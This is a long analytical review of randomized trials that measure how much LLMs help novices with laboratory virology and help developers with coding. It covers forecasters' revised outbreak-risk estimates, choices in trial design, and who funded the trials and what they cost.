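| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Overall, the forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and most thought the work would be easier for beginners than it was.

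The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest off. Their main mistake seems to have been about beginners rather than AI, since they expected AI to raise the success rate by only about a third, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it.

Parry and colleagues warn that these comparisons are noisy. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for people with LLMs (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters ranked lowest and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples. The ordering is therefore likely but not certain, and it depends on the outcome of a single trial.

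The forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

If the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The downward shift is therefore probably real. It is harder to say how much of it the trial caused, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and no comparison group answered again without learning the results.

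The shift was also tiny compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave only slightly lower estimates of the risk, with a median of 0.18%. Forecasters' estimates moved closer together in the second survey.

### Why the risk estimate moved so little

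A novice's laboratory skill is only one of the factors that affect whether AI leads to an outbreak. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats it as one of three barriers that AI might lower, along with identifying a dangerous pathogen and planning an attack. Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, which depend little on novices' abilities. The forecast was for 2028, when the models from the trial would be three years old.

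The forecasters' answers fit this explanation. After learning the results, they lowered their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus from start to finish much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

Parry and colleagues also asked what people would believe if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% did, while the control group stayed at 5%, the median was 0.7%, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk. If 50% did, the median was 1.3%.

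These three answers lie close to a straight line:

risk (in %) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate with LLMs (in %)

The risk on this line would still be 0.2% if no novice succeeded. Most of the risk at a 5% success rate comes from sources other than novices' success, so a trial in which few novices succeed can't lower the estimate much.

However, forecasters initially expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.7% on this line, but their median risk estimate at the time was 0.3%. One possible reason is that a jump from 5% to 25% within a year would be alarming in itself, as a sign of rapid progress. Another is that people may overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

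An earlier survey gives some support to the second explanation. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic causing 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Bio hazards* reports that the latest models score about as well as such teams. When Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, o3 had already beaten most individual virologists, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys asked different people and the earlier one had other conditions besides the virology test.

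The forecasters did not expect a repeat of the trial to produce a large effect soon. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to be careful with these forecasts.

### Did the benchmarks overstate the danger?

Hong and colleagues conclude that their trial showed "a gap between in silico benchmarks and real-world utility". The case for reassurance is fairly strong, because 73 of the 77 people with LLMs failed to complete the core tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and models that did very well on virology questions. The models' test scores were not enough to show that beginners could now do this work.

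Righetti wrote in the essay for METR that the result led several people to revise their risk estimates "somewhat downwards". He thinks it suggests the risk was lower than most experts had believed from the benchmarks alone. Anthropic saw something similar in its own laboratory study. In a September 2025 post quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company said it had found no evidence of uplift and that all participants, including those with only the internet, "did surprisingly well".

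One objection is that the trial was too small to reassure anybody. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* itself describes a positive trend across most steps. Concluding that AI gave beginners no help repeats the mistake readers made with the RAND and OpenAI studies.

That is right, but the trial still rules out the large effects that had worried people most. The LLM group's four successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. On the forecasters' line, 13% corresponds to an outbreak risk of a little under 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for a success rate of 5%. By the forecasters' own estimates, then, any increase in risk that the trial lacked the power to detect would be less than a doubling, at least for the models it tested.

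A second objection concerns those models. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic considered its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user do dangerous research. For its current models, the company said the evidence was "no longer certain". If Anthropic is right, a reassuring result from 2025 could be correct but a poor guide to the risks of current models.

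Evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute also points to larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding concerns written plans, and Zhang and colleagues' screen-based study also gives reason to expect a large effect on those. The second is evidence of uplift only if similar novices did worse without AI, and more than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture without it.

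The results of any trial that takes months will be out of date when they appear. Righetti's proposal for regular trials, with cheaper tests in between, works only if developers can reverse their decisions. If a later trial reveals a problem, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, a trial would have to come before release.

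### Are novices the right people to test?

A third objection is that trials of novices test the wrong people. Trained people know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from more capable models first. By the time a trial detects a large effect on novices, experts may have been benefiting for a long time. Past attackers also had relevant training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

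The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to kill on a huge scale. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

The calculation depends on experts being no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm, and the two historical cases give some reason to doubt that. An expert may also be thousands of times as likely to succeed as a beginner whose chance is close to zero. The argument from numbers is therefore weakest when novices can do very little, which is roughly what Active Site found, and it gets stronger as novices become more capable.

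Both groups seem worth testing, but expert uplift has been studied less rigorously. There appears to be no randomized laboratory trial of trained biologists. MCNAIR independently reviewed how Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The decision depended mostly on human evaluations, which may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

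Two months before the trial's results appeared, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments which count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. This case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome the barrier, but it can't show how many others tried and failed, which is what a trial measures. Making explosives also requires different skills from growing a virus.

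### How people used the developer slowdown

METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced developers reached a much wider audience. Fortune presented the result as a challenge to the dominant story about AI and productivity. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a blog post, reports that people who liked the result used it to mock the hype about AI, while people who disliked it dismissed the method.

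METR had expected readers to overgeneralize, partly because many people had done so with an earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete. They had taken that paper to be about all tasks rather than software tasks that a computer can score.

Some people changed their minds about AI coding tools before there was any new trial. The same blog post cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose views shifted between October 2025 and January 2026. METR didn't publish its second set of figures until late February, so they can't have caused that shift.

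Some people misread those figures. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That estimate covered only the ten returning developers and was neither statistically significant nor, in METR's view, reliable. The February update also spread more slowly than the original result. One writer remembered the slowdown being "all over the place" but came across the update only months later (Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

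A few commentators revised what they had written. An earlier version of Dubach's article *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* called the 39-point gap between what developers believed and what METR measured the most important number in the study. The October 2026 version adds that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish current gains, and cites other research linking AI to both faster software delivery and greater instability. The title still says that productivity hasn't moved, which is a stronger claim than that evidence supports.

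It is unclear how much economists changed their minds. Nobody seems to have surveyed METR's economics experts again after the trial, as Parry and colleagues did with their forecasters.

### Forecasts of AI-driven research

The effect on forecasts is easier to follow at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed predictions of when AI will automate AI research. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The change came five months after METR reported the slowdown, but the timing alone does not show that the trial caused it.

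METR's trial played a small role in the forecasters' revision. They said that improvements to their model mattered more than new evidence. About two years of the five-year delay in their forecast came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, partly because they had corrected an error and allowed for diminishing returns. They cited the trial in a footnote, as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. But one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that a good uplift study every six months would provide a much better trend to extrapolate than the benchmark they were using.

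By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had made uplift its preferred method. In the simple version, the quantity that grows exponentially is U − 1, where U is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when U reached 20. The waiting time in months is then

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (U − 1)].

With U = 2, this gives a wait of about 21 months. METR's second trial suggested lower values of U. An 18% reduction in completion time means working about 1.2 times as fast, which gives a wait of about 33 months. A 4% reduction means working about 1.04 times as fast (1 / 0.96), which gives about 44 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on U, which METR tried to measure but could not measure reliably.

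Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as "something like a lower bound", because METR believed that its figures understated the benefit. This is too strong as a statistical claim, because the confidence interval for the new developers includes tasks taking 9% longer with AI. That would make U less than 1, and the formula has no answer for such values.

The growth rate has a similar problem. It draws on two surveys of Anthropic's employees, who put their speedup at 1.25 times in the first and 4 times in the second, about seven months later. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this matters less for the trend unless the exaggeration is growing. However, METR's first group of developers also believed they were working about 1.25 times as fast, when AI had slowed them down. If the same was true of Anthropic's employees in the first survey, there was no initial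 gain to double. The two surveys also chose their respondents differently and used different kinds of average.

The group shortened its timelines slightly in this update. It used the second trial as a rough lower bound, but most of its confidence came from employee surveys, revenue and other forecasters' judgement.

### Official reports, company safeguards and laws

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide-ranging review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks, cites the slowdown as an exception. Many studies have found gains from AI, it says, but one found that experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex coding tasks. The report uses this contrast to argue that the evidence on how AI augments people is inconclusive. The summary is fair, but it omits that the developers were working on projects they already knew very well.

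The review appeared in February 2026, too early to include Active Site's results, and mentions an industry-funded novice trial whose results were not yet available. It calls the evidence on biological uplift "mixed", citing earlier studies that found small or insignificant effects and an Anthropic study in which AI gave substantial help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the Anthropic study as a comparison of groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan. The review calls for larger studies to confirm such findings.

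In its July 2025 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave companies credit for running uplift trials, regardless of what the trials found. Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to receive any. This kind of scorecard may encourage companies to run trials.

Companies' decisions about safeguards are a better test of the results' influence. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. It called the decision precautionary. OpenAI gave a similar reason for strengthening safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5, saying that it lacked "definitive evidence". Both companies acted before Active Site's results were available. *Bio hazards* attributes developers' recent safety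 measures partly to benchmark scores, the kind of evidence that the trial later called into question.

Righetti, who helped produce the null result, argues that companies should build safeguards early rather than relax them in response to it. Good safeguards take months to build, and developers learn from using them, for example how to avoid blocking legitimate scientists. A company that waited for a trial to find a large effect would have to build its safeguards in a hurry or delay its next model.

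Anthropic revised its safety policy on February 24, 2026, six days after Hong and colleagues published their paper. The old policy was a set of if-then commitments tied to thresholds of ability. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the change, the company found these thresholds "far more ambiguous than anticipated". Its models knew enough biology to pass the readily available tests, but there was too little evidence to make a strong public case that the risk was high. Under the new policy, Anthropic will publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

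According to the same summary, California, New York and the European Union have included principles from voluntary policies like Anthropic's in emerging legislation. Uplift studies could therefore affect the law indirectly, by influencing the thresholds that companies choose and legislators later borrow. But a law that borrows such a principle is not evidence that legislators acted on the results of any particular trial.

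## The choices and trade-offs in designing an uplift trial

An LLM is harder to control as a treatment than a drug, which researchers can keep the same for every patient in the treatment group and usually keep from everyone else. A developer can change a model in the middle of a trial without telling anyone, and people in the control group often have a similar model on their phones. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025 about how they handled such difficulties, and grouped the answers under nine challenges.

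*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (RAND, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers, out of 53 approached. Only one worked for an AI company, probably because companies restrict what their staff can disclose, so the interviews offer little information about trials inside companies. Fourteen worked for US institutions. Many of the names came from other interviewees, and two of the paper's ten authors had also worked on Active Site's trial, so these are the views of a fairly small circle. The interviews took place just as METR was starting its second developer trial. By the time RAND published the paper, METR's trial had run into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem missing from the paper's list.

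Paskov and colleagues match each challenge to the kinds of validity it threatens. A trial has construct validity if its tasks, conditions and measurements match what the researchers want to study. A typing test, for example, would have poor construct validity as a measure of programming skill. A trial has internal validity if AI, and not something else, caused the difference between the groups. It has external validity if the result also holds for other people, tasks and settings.

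| Challenge | Validity at risk | How specific to LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the trial | Construct, internal | Highly |
| Choosing what the control group may use | Construct | Partly |
| Differing and growing skill with AI | Internal, external | Partly |
| AI or its advice reaching the control group | Internal | Partly |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Internal, external | Partly |
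| Tasks that cover only part of the real activity | Construct | Slightly |
| Recruiting the right people | External | Slightly |
| Secrecy about methods | External | Slightly |
| Applying results to later models | External | Slightly |

"Partly" means that other fields have the same problem, but their usual remedies do not work well enough for LLMs. "Slightly" means that those remedies mostly still work. Some of these ratings are debatable. For example, psychotherapy trials cannot hide the treatment from patients either, and drug companies rarely replace a drug with a stronger one every few months.

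*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for such trials, adds another kind of validity, which is whether the data are strong enough to support the conclusion. A trial can do well on one kind and badly on another, as when perfect random assignment combined with a poor measure gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

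### Whom to recruit

Researchers often recruit people who are easy to reach. The Los Alamos pilot used the laboratory's own employees, whereas Active Site advertised around Boston. Recruiting colleagues is quicker, and may be the only option if participants need a security clearance. But McCaslin and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people with experience of uplift studies, warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that an AI company's employees may be better with technology than most attackers, and that people with clearances may know more about the subject. Colleagues may also help one another, which makes measures of individual performance unreliable.

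Active Site chose novices, while half of OpenAI's participants were biologists with doctorates. Trials of experts are harder to run, partly because experts' time is expensive. Novices can attempt an established procedure for which researchers know what success looks like. Experts may already be able to do it, which leaves AI little to add, so a trial of experts may need a new problem whose answer nobody knows in advance. Righetti, in the essay for METR, adds that research on new weapons-related designs would need stricter oversight, and that some of the most important threats involve teams of experts. A trial with 50 teams of three in each of two groups would need 300 experts.

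### What the control group may use

AI is now built into search engines and everyday software, so researchers have to decide how much of it the control group may use. Active Site blocked all LLMs, including the AI summaries above search results. Bean and colleagues' medical trial let the control group use whatever they normally would at home. A strict ban shows more clearly what LLMs have changed. If the control group can use AI, the trial instead measures what an extra AI tool adds to what people already use, and that comparison changes as AI spreads.

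Some developers have tried to tie the comparison to a fixed date, as in Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources", which McCaslin and colleagues cite. But the internet of 2023 is hard to recreate, because blocking chatbots does not remove web pages that people have since written with AI.

The choice of baseline can change the result greatly. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with an AI-free internet, 20% with the models already on the market, and 24% with a new model. The new model's risk ratio is 2.4 against the AI-free internet, which measures how far AI has changed what people can do, and 1.2 against the existing models, which measures what releasing this model would add. A developer deciding on a release would naturally look at the second ratio, but four successive models that each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2 would together double it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), even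 though no single release looks alarming. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Some participants may break whatever rule the trial sets on AI use. People in the control group can easily open a chatbot at home, whereas in a drug trial they probably could not get the drug. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate becomes 12.5%, and the apparent gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5. To have 80% power, the trial would then need about 375 people per group instead of about 200.

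Bonuses for success may help a trial imitate a determined attacker, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour without bonuses, while Merali paid translators extra for good work. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without losing money, so that researchers could exclude their data. However, excluding rule-breakers would leave an unusually obedient control group to compare with an unfiltered AI group.

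AI can also reach the control group indirectly, when someone with access passes on what they learned. Active Site kept its two groups in separate spaces. Separating people is difficult in an office or a school, so researchers may have to assign whole teams or classes to one condition. Teammates tend to resemble one another, so assigning 100 people as ten teams provides less information than assigning them individually.

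Finally, participants know which group they are in. People without AI may become discouraged, which exaggerates AI's effect, or work harder to prove they can manage without AI, which understates it. Whether researchers should try to remove the effect of such reactions depends on what they want to know. An employer may want to count the extra effort people make because they are enthusiastic about AI, but someone assessing what a model can do would not.

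### Set tasks or real work

In GitHub's trial, every programmer built the same web server, while METR's developers worked on their own projects. With a set task, everyone faces the same difficulty, other researchers can repeat the trial, and participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, as developers did in METR's second trial (2026). Using real work avoids the risk that AI happens to be good at the chosen exercise and little else. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift".

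Researchers cannot ask participants to do real weapons work, so they use a harmless substitute. They can give participants a written procedure and study hands-on skill closely, or give them only a goal and study the whole activity in less detail. Letting participants choose their own method is more realistic, but each extra method may need its own equipment. A trial that finds no uplift for one method does not rule out uplift for others.

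Screen-based tasks avoid most of these practical limits, so Zhang and colleagues could include 210 of them. But many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that planning on paper was a good stand-in for a realistic threat.

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five requirements for a laboratory task. It should be safe, hard enough that very few people can do it without AI, and similar to what an attacker would need to do. Participants should be able to attempt later parts after failing earlier ones, and the results should not depend on an observer's opinion.

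They think finding a task both hard and realistic enough would take a huge amount of testing, so they suggest starting with a realistic task and making it harder, for example with a short deadline or mislabelled samples. This would leave more room for AI to help. But unless attackers would face similar obstacles, the trial might measure how well AI solves problems the researchers invented.

### One fixed model or the newest available

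Paskov and colleagues rate only one challenge, keeping the treatment the same throughout the trial, as highly specific to LLMs. The cybersecurity researcher described planning a trial around a public model that later began refusing many more requests. The model kept its name, but the earlier version was no longer available. Developers can also change the software around a model, including its hidden instructions, safety filters and tools, and often do so without announcing it.

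If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the combined effect of two versions. If it reaches only some people, members of the same group no longer get the same treatment. Both problems are more likely in long trials.

The Los Alamos pilot gave its AI group one model, o1. Limiting participants to one model makes it clear which model the result applies to, and a developer assessing a particular release needs to know that. However, the model may be out of date by the time the results appear, and participants can't check its answers with a second model.

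Active Site instead added new models from three companies as they came out. This is closer to how people use AI, but it makes it impossible to tell how much any one model contributed. Models added late may also have little effect. Claude Opus 4.1 became available on August 18, four days before the trial ended. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 arrived about halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it.

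Merali's trials take a third approach, randomly assigning people to models of different ages and sizes. This can reveal a trend across models, but it divides the participants into smaller groups. Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants. But if Active Site had divided its 153 people among a control group and two models, each group would have had only 51.

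### How much training in AI use to give

Some people get much more out of an LLM than others do. The one interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure what people can do with a model now or what they could do with it in a few years. Another interviewee complained that safety studies often measure the first when readers care about the second.

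Giving participants extensive training brings a trial closer to measuring the model's full potential. For tests of the worst case, most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees favoured either extensive training or recruiting experienced users. Little or no training gives a better estimate of what ordinary users gain today. METR gave its first group of developers a 30-minute introduction to Cursor, while Active Site gave all participants four hours of general training.

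Researchers must also decide who gets the training. If only the AI group does, its members may learn useful things about the subject along with the prompting advice, and the measured effect of AI will include the benefit of that knowledge. Active Site avoided this problem by giving both groups a general course, but participants may not have learned what they most needed, such as how to ask for help with a failing experiment.

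Trained participants can do worse than untrained ones. In Harvard's trial of consultants, those who received prompting materials did worse on the case designed to mislead GPT-4 than those who had only the model, possibly because the materials made them more willing to trust the AI. McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees had also seen participants rely on AI so much that they neglected the rest of the internet. Training should therefore probably cover when to doubt the model as well as how to prompt it.

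### Which outcome to count

Active Site judged its trial by whether people completed three tasks, while the Los Alamos pilot put more weight on a detailed record of each stage. Completion is closer to what matters in a real threat, because an attacker can't use an incomplete virus. But completion is rare, and an average over the whole process can hide a large effect on one stage.

For example, suppose that a project has three steps, that 40% of people succeed at each, and that success at one step does not affect the others. The completion rate is 0.4³ = 6.4%. If AI raises the success rate to 50% at one step only, completion rises to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. To have 80% power, a trial measuring that step alone would need about 380 people per group, but one measuring completion would need about 4,100.

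Researchers who measure steps must name the important ones in advance, or they risk picking out a result that arose by chance. A gain at one step may make no difference if everybody fails at the next. Active Site ended up using both approaches, because its low completion rate led Hong and colleagues to add the analysis of 22 smaller steps.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who would abandon significance tests altogether, suggest basing the size of the AI group on the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest a group of at least 100 people, so that researchers might see a success that happens about once in 100 attempts. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including such a success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and a 95% chance would take about 300 people. Researchers would also need a control group of similar size to tell whether the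 successful person had needed AI. Detailed observation is a good way to discover how AI helps, but measuring how much it helps requires a comparison.

### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

Several of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted organisations to build shared libraries of tasks. Groups would no longer each have to design and test their own tasks, and results from different trials would be easier to compare. Someone would still have to show that the tasks resemble the real activity, and a poor task would mislead everyone who used it. Published tasks can also leak, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' study.

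If researchers agreed on baselines for what control groups may use, a risk ratio of 1.5 would mean much the same in two different trials. Control groups could still cheat, and a baseline would eventually stop describing how people live unless researchers updated it. They would also need to keep a separate record of the total change, or they would not notice the small updates adding up.

Developers could save versions of their models and guarantee access to them for the length of a trial. This would prevent unannounced changes to the model during the trial and let others repeat the work later. But it depends on the developers' cooperation, and a repeat with the same model a year later could still give a different result because people keep getting better at using AI.

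Companies often release products to some customers before others. If they chose the order at random, or at least for reasons unrelated to customers' skill, researchers could compare customers who had the product with those still waiting. Such phased rollouts would cost little and let researchers study real users doing real work. But they can't measure uplift before any release, and they are of little use for studying misuse, since researchers cannot count attempts to make weapons among ordinary customers. Customers on the waiting list may also use a competitor's model.

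Researchers could first test a trial design on AI agents instead of people, which might reveal confusing instructions or an easy way to cheat. But agents would be a poor guide to how people behave. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, simulated patients failed to predict the problems that real users had.

A stricter significance threshold would reduce false alarms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% instead of the usual 5% for new claims about AI's effects. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with 80% power would then take about 1,160 people per group instead of 680. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 people in total. In biology trials, where missing a real effect is the more dangerous mistake, the stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely unless the trial grows. Nobody has tested whether following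 the paper's 33 guidelines improves trials.

Even with these remedies, a trial takes longer to repeat than a benchmark. Righetti suggests that, if decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as developers release new models. Romero-Severson and colleagues would instead run a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then build benchmarks from those points to test later models. That would be much cheaper, but the benchmarks would reflect the mistakes and habits of the people in the original trials. As users and models changed, researchers would need new trials to check that the benchmarks were still predictive.

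## Who paid for the trials and what they cost

Regular trials would need reliable funders, and Open Philanthropy has so far contributed little. Its only clearly documented grant for randomized trials with human participants was $54,650 for Merali's work, about 3% of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. Three other organisations paid for Active Site's trial, and METR relies on general donations.

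| Study | Who paid | Type of money | Published amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merali's translator trial | Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Project grant | $54,650 for a series of trials | Good Ventures |
| Merali's trial of consultants, analysts and managers | Coefficient Giving | Financial support, possibly the same grant | Not given | Merali |
| RAND's planning exercise | Unnamed supporters and RAND itself | Gifts and operating income | Not given | Mouton and colleagues |
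| OpenAI's study of 100 participants | OpenAI | Company money | Not given | OpenAI |
| METR's two developer trials | METR's donors | General support | Not given | METR |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Grants, partly from industry | $1.9 million in total | Hong and colleagues; METR |

GitHub, like OpenAI, tested its own product, and Harvard Business School funded the study of consultants.

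### Where the money came from

METR's first large donation came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, funds pooled by Longview Philanthropy, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR does not name Open Philanthropy as a supporter, but says it has many supporters besides those it names. METR's *Why donate?* lists the first developer trial among the work that donations supported, but does not link it to any particular donor. Becker and colleagues do not name a funder either.

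METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It was previously open to such donations within limits, according to its fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user elizabethbarnes. For example, it would not take them from senior decision-makers, and they had to make up less than half of its funding.

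Active Site took money from industry as well as philanthropy. Its three funders were the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, an American family foundation, and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Sentinel Bio says its money comes from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America who have no influence over its grants, but this description does not identify the donors behind its share.

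The funders advised on parts of the trial's design but had no authority over it, according to Hong and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. When the Forum announced its grant in *Latest from the FMF*, it had said that a review by independent experts in biosafety and national security would determine whether and when the results came out. Staff at six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped design or run the trial.

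RAND does not say which supporters' gifts paid for its exercise, so its report leaves open whether Open Philanthropy contributed. AI companies gave RAND secure access to the models.

Open Philanthropy has funded SecureBio, whose staff worked on the screen-based study by Zhang and colleagues. It gave SecureBio $1,420,937 over three years for research on reducing risks from biotechnology and $340,000 for an early-warning system for pathogens. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* lists another grant of $37,000 to improve AI benchmarks. Open Philanthropy did not describe any of these grants as funding for a trial, so they are not evidence that it paid for one.

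Governments have also run trials. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos began assessing how GPT-4o could help people with laboratory tasks in July 2024, before its ten-person pilot. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's work among earlier hands-on studies, which they say had at most ten participants, were short, or both.

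### What a trial costs

In the essay for METR, Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. That sounds expensive, but the trial was long. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the cost per hour of participation was

$1,900,000 / (153 × 37 × 4) ≈ $84.

Labelled video covered 143 hours, or 29%, of the developers' work in METR's first trial, which implies that they worked for about 493 hours in total. At $150 an hour, their pay came to about $74,000. Paying the economists and machine-learning experts for their forecasts could have added at most about $6,000. These figures exclude the salaries of METR's researchers, which may well have been the largest cost.

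METR's second trial covered more than 800 tasks at $50 an hour. If those tasks also took two hours on average, the developers earned about $80,000 in total, compared with about $240,000 at the old rate. The pay cut let METR collect over three times as many tasks as in the first trial for about the same money, but it probably made the result less reliable, since METR thinks the lower pay worsened the selection effects.

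Merali's trials were far cheaper because participants did short tasks online. Even if the whole $54,650 had gone to the first trial, it would have cost about $182 for each of the 300 translators.

Active Site's trial cost nearly as much as the $2 million that Open Philanthropy spent on its broader 2023 call, but this was not unusual for the funder's work on measuring AI. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Open Science $1.7 million over two years for a benchmark of how well LLMs can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. It also gave Stanford University $880,000 for a large experiment on research ideas generated by LLM agents. The $25 million it spent on the benchmark call would have paid for about 13 trials as expensive as Active Site's.

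### Why an extra model is cheap and a benchmark can be expensive

Righetti says most of a trial's costs are fixed. Researchers have to design and test the tasks, get ethics approval and equip a laboratory whether they study one model or three.

Suppose these fixed costs are $1 million and each participant costs another $6,000. A trial with two groups of 75 people then costs $1.9 million. Testing a second model with a third group of 75 adds $450,000, or 24%, because the new group shares the laboratory, the tasks and the control group. Two separate trials would cost $3.8 million. Giving the existing AI group both models would add almost no cost, but would not show which model helped.

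Detecting a doubling of the success rate in Active Site's core sequence would take around 440 people per group. At $12,400 per person, a trial of 880 people would cost about $11 million. With the invented split between fixed and variable costs, it would cost about $6.3 million, although a trial that size might need a second laboratory.

Righetti compares the trial's cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two biology benchmarks. The LAB-Bench figure probably comes from Open Philanthropy's $2,946,250 grant to FutureHouse, since the amounts closely match.

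A finished benchmark is cheap to run on another model, but Righetti argues that much of a biology benchmark's value came from showing that models still did worse than experts, and that models now beat most such benchmarks within months. A benchmark that cost $0.4 million and provides that reassurance for six months costs $0.8 million per year, while one that cost $2.9 million and provides it for a year costs $2.9 million per year. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, so the cost gap between trials and benchmarks is narrower than it first appears, at least for the more expensive benchmark.

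In its 2025 call for proposals on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. It wanted new benchmarks with tasks that would take world-class experts days or more. Such tasks should remain useful for longer, but they cost more to write and check.

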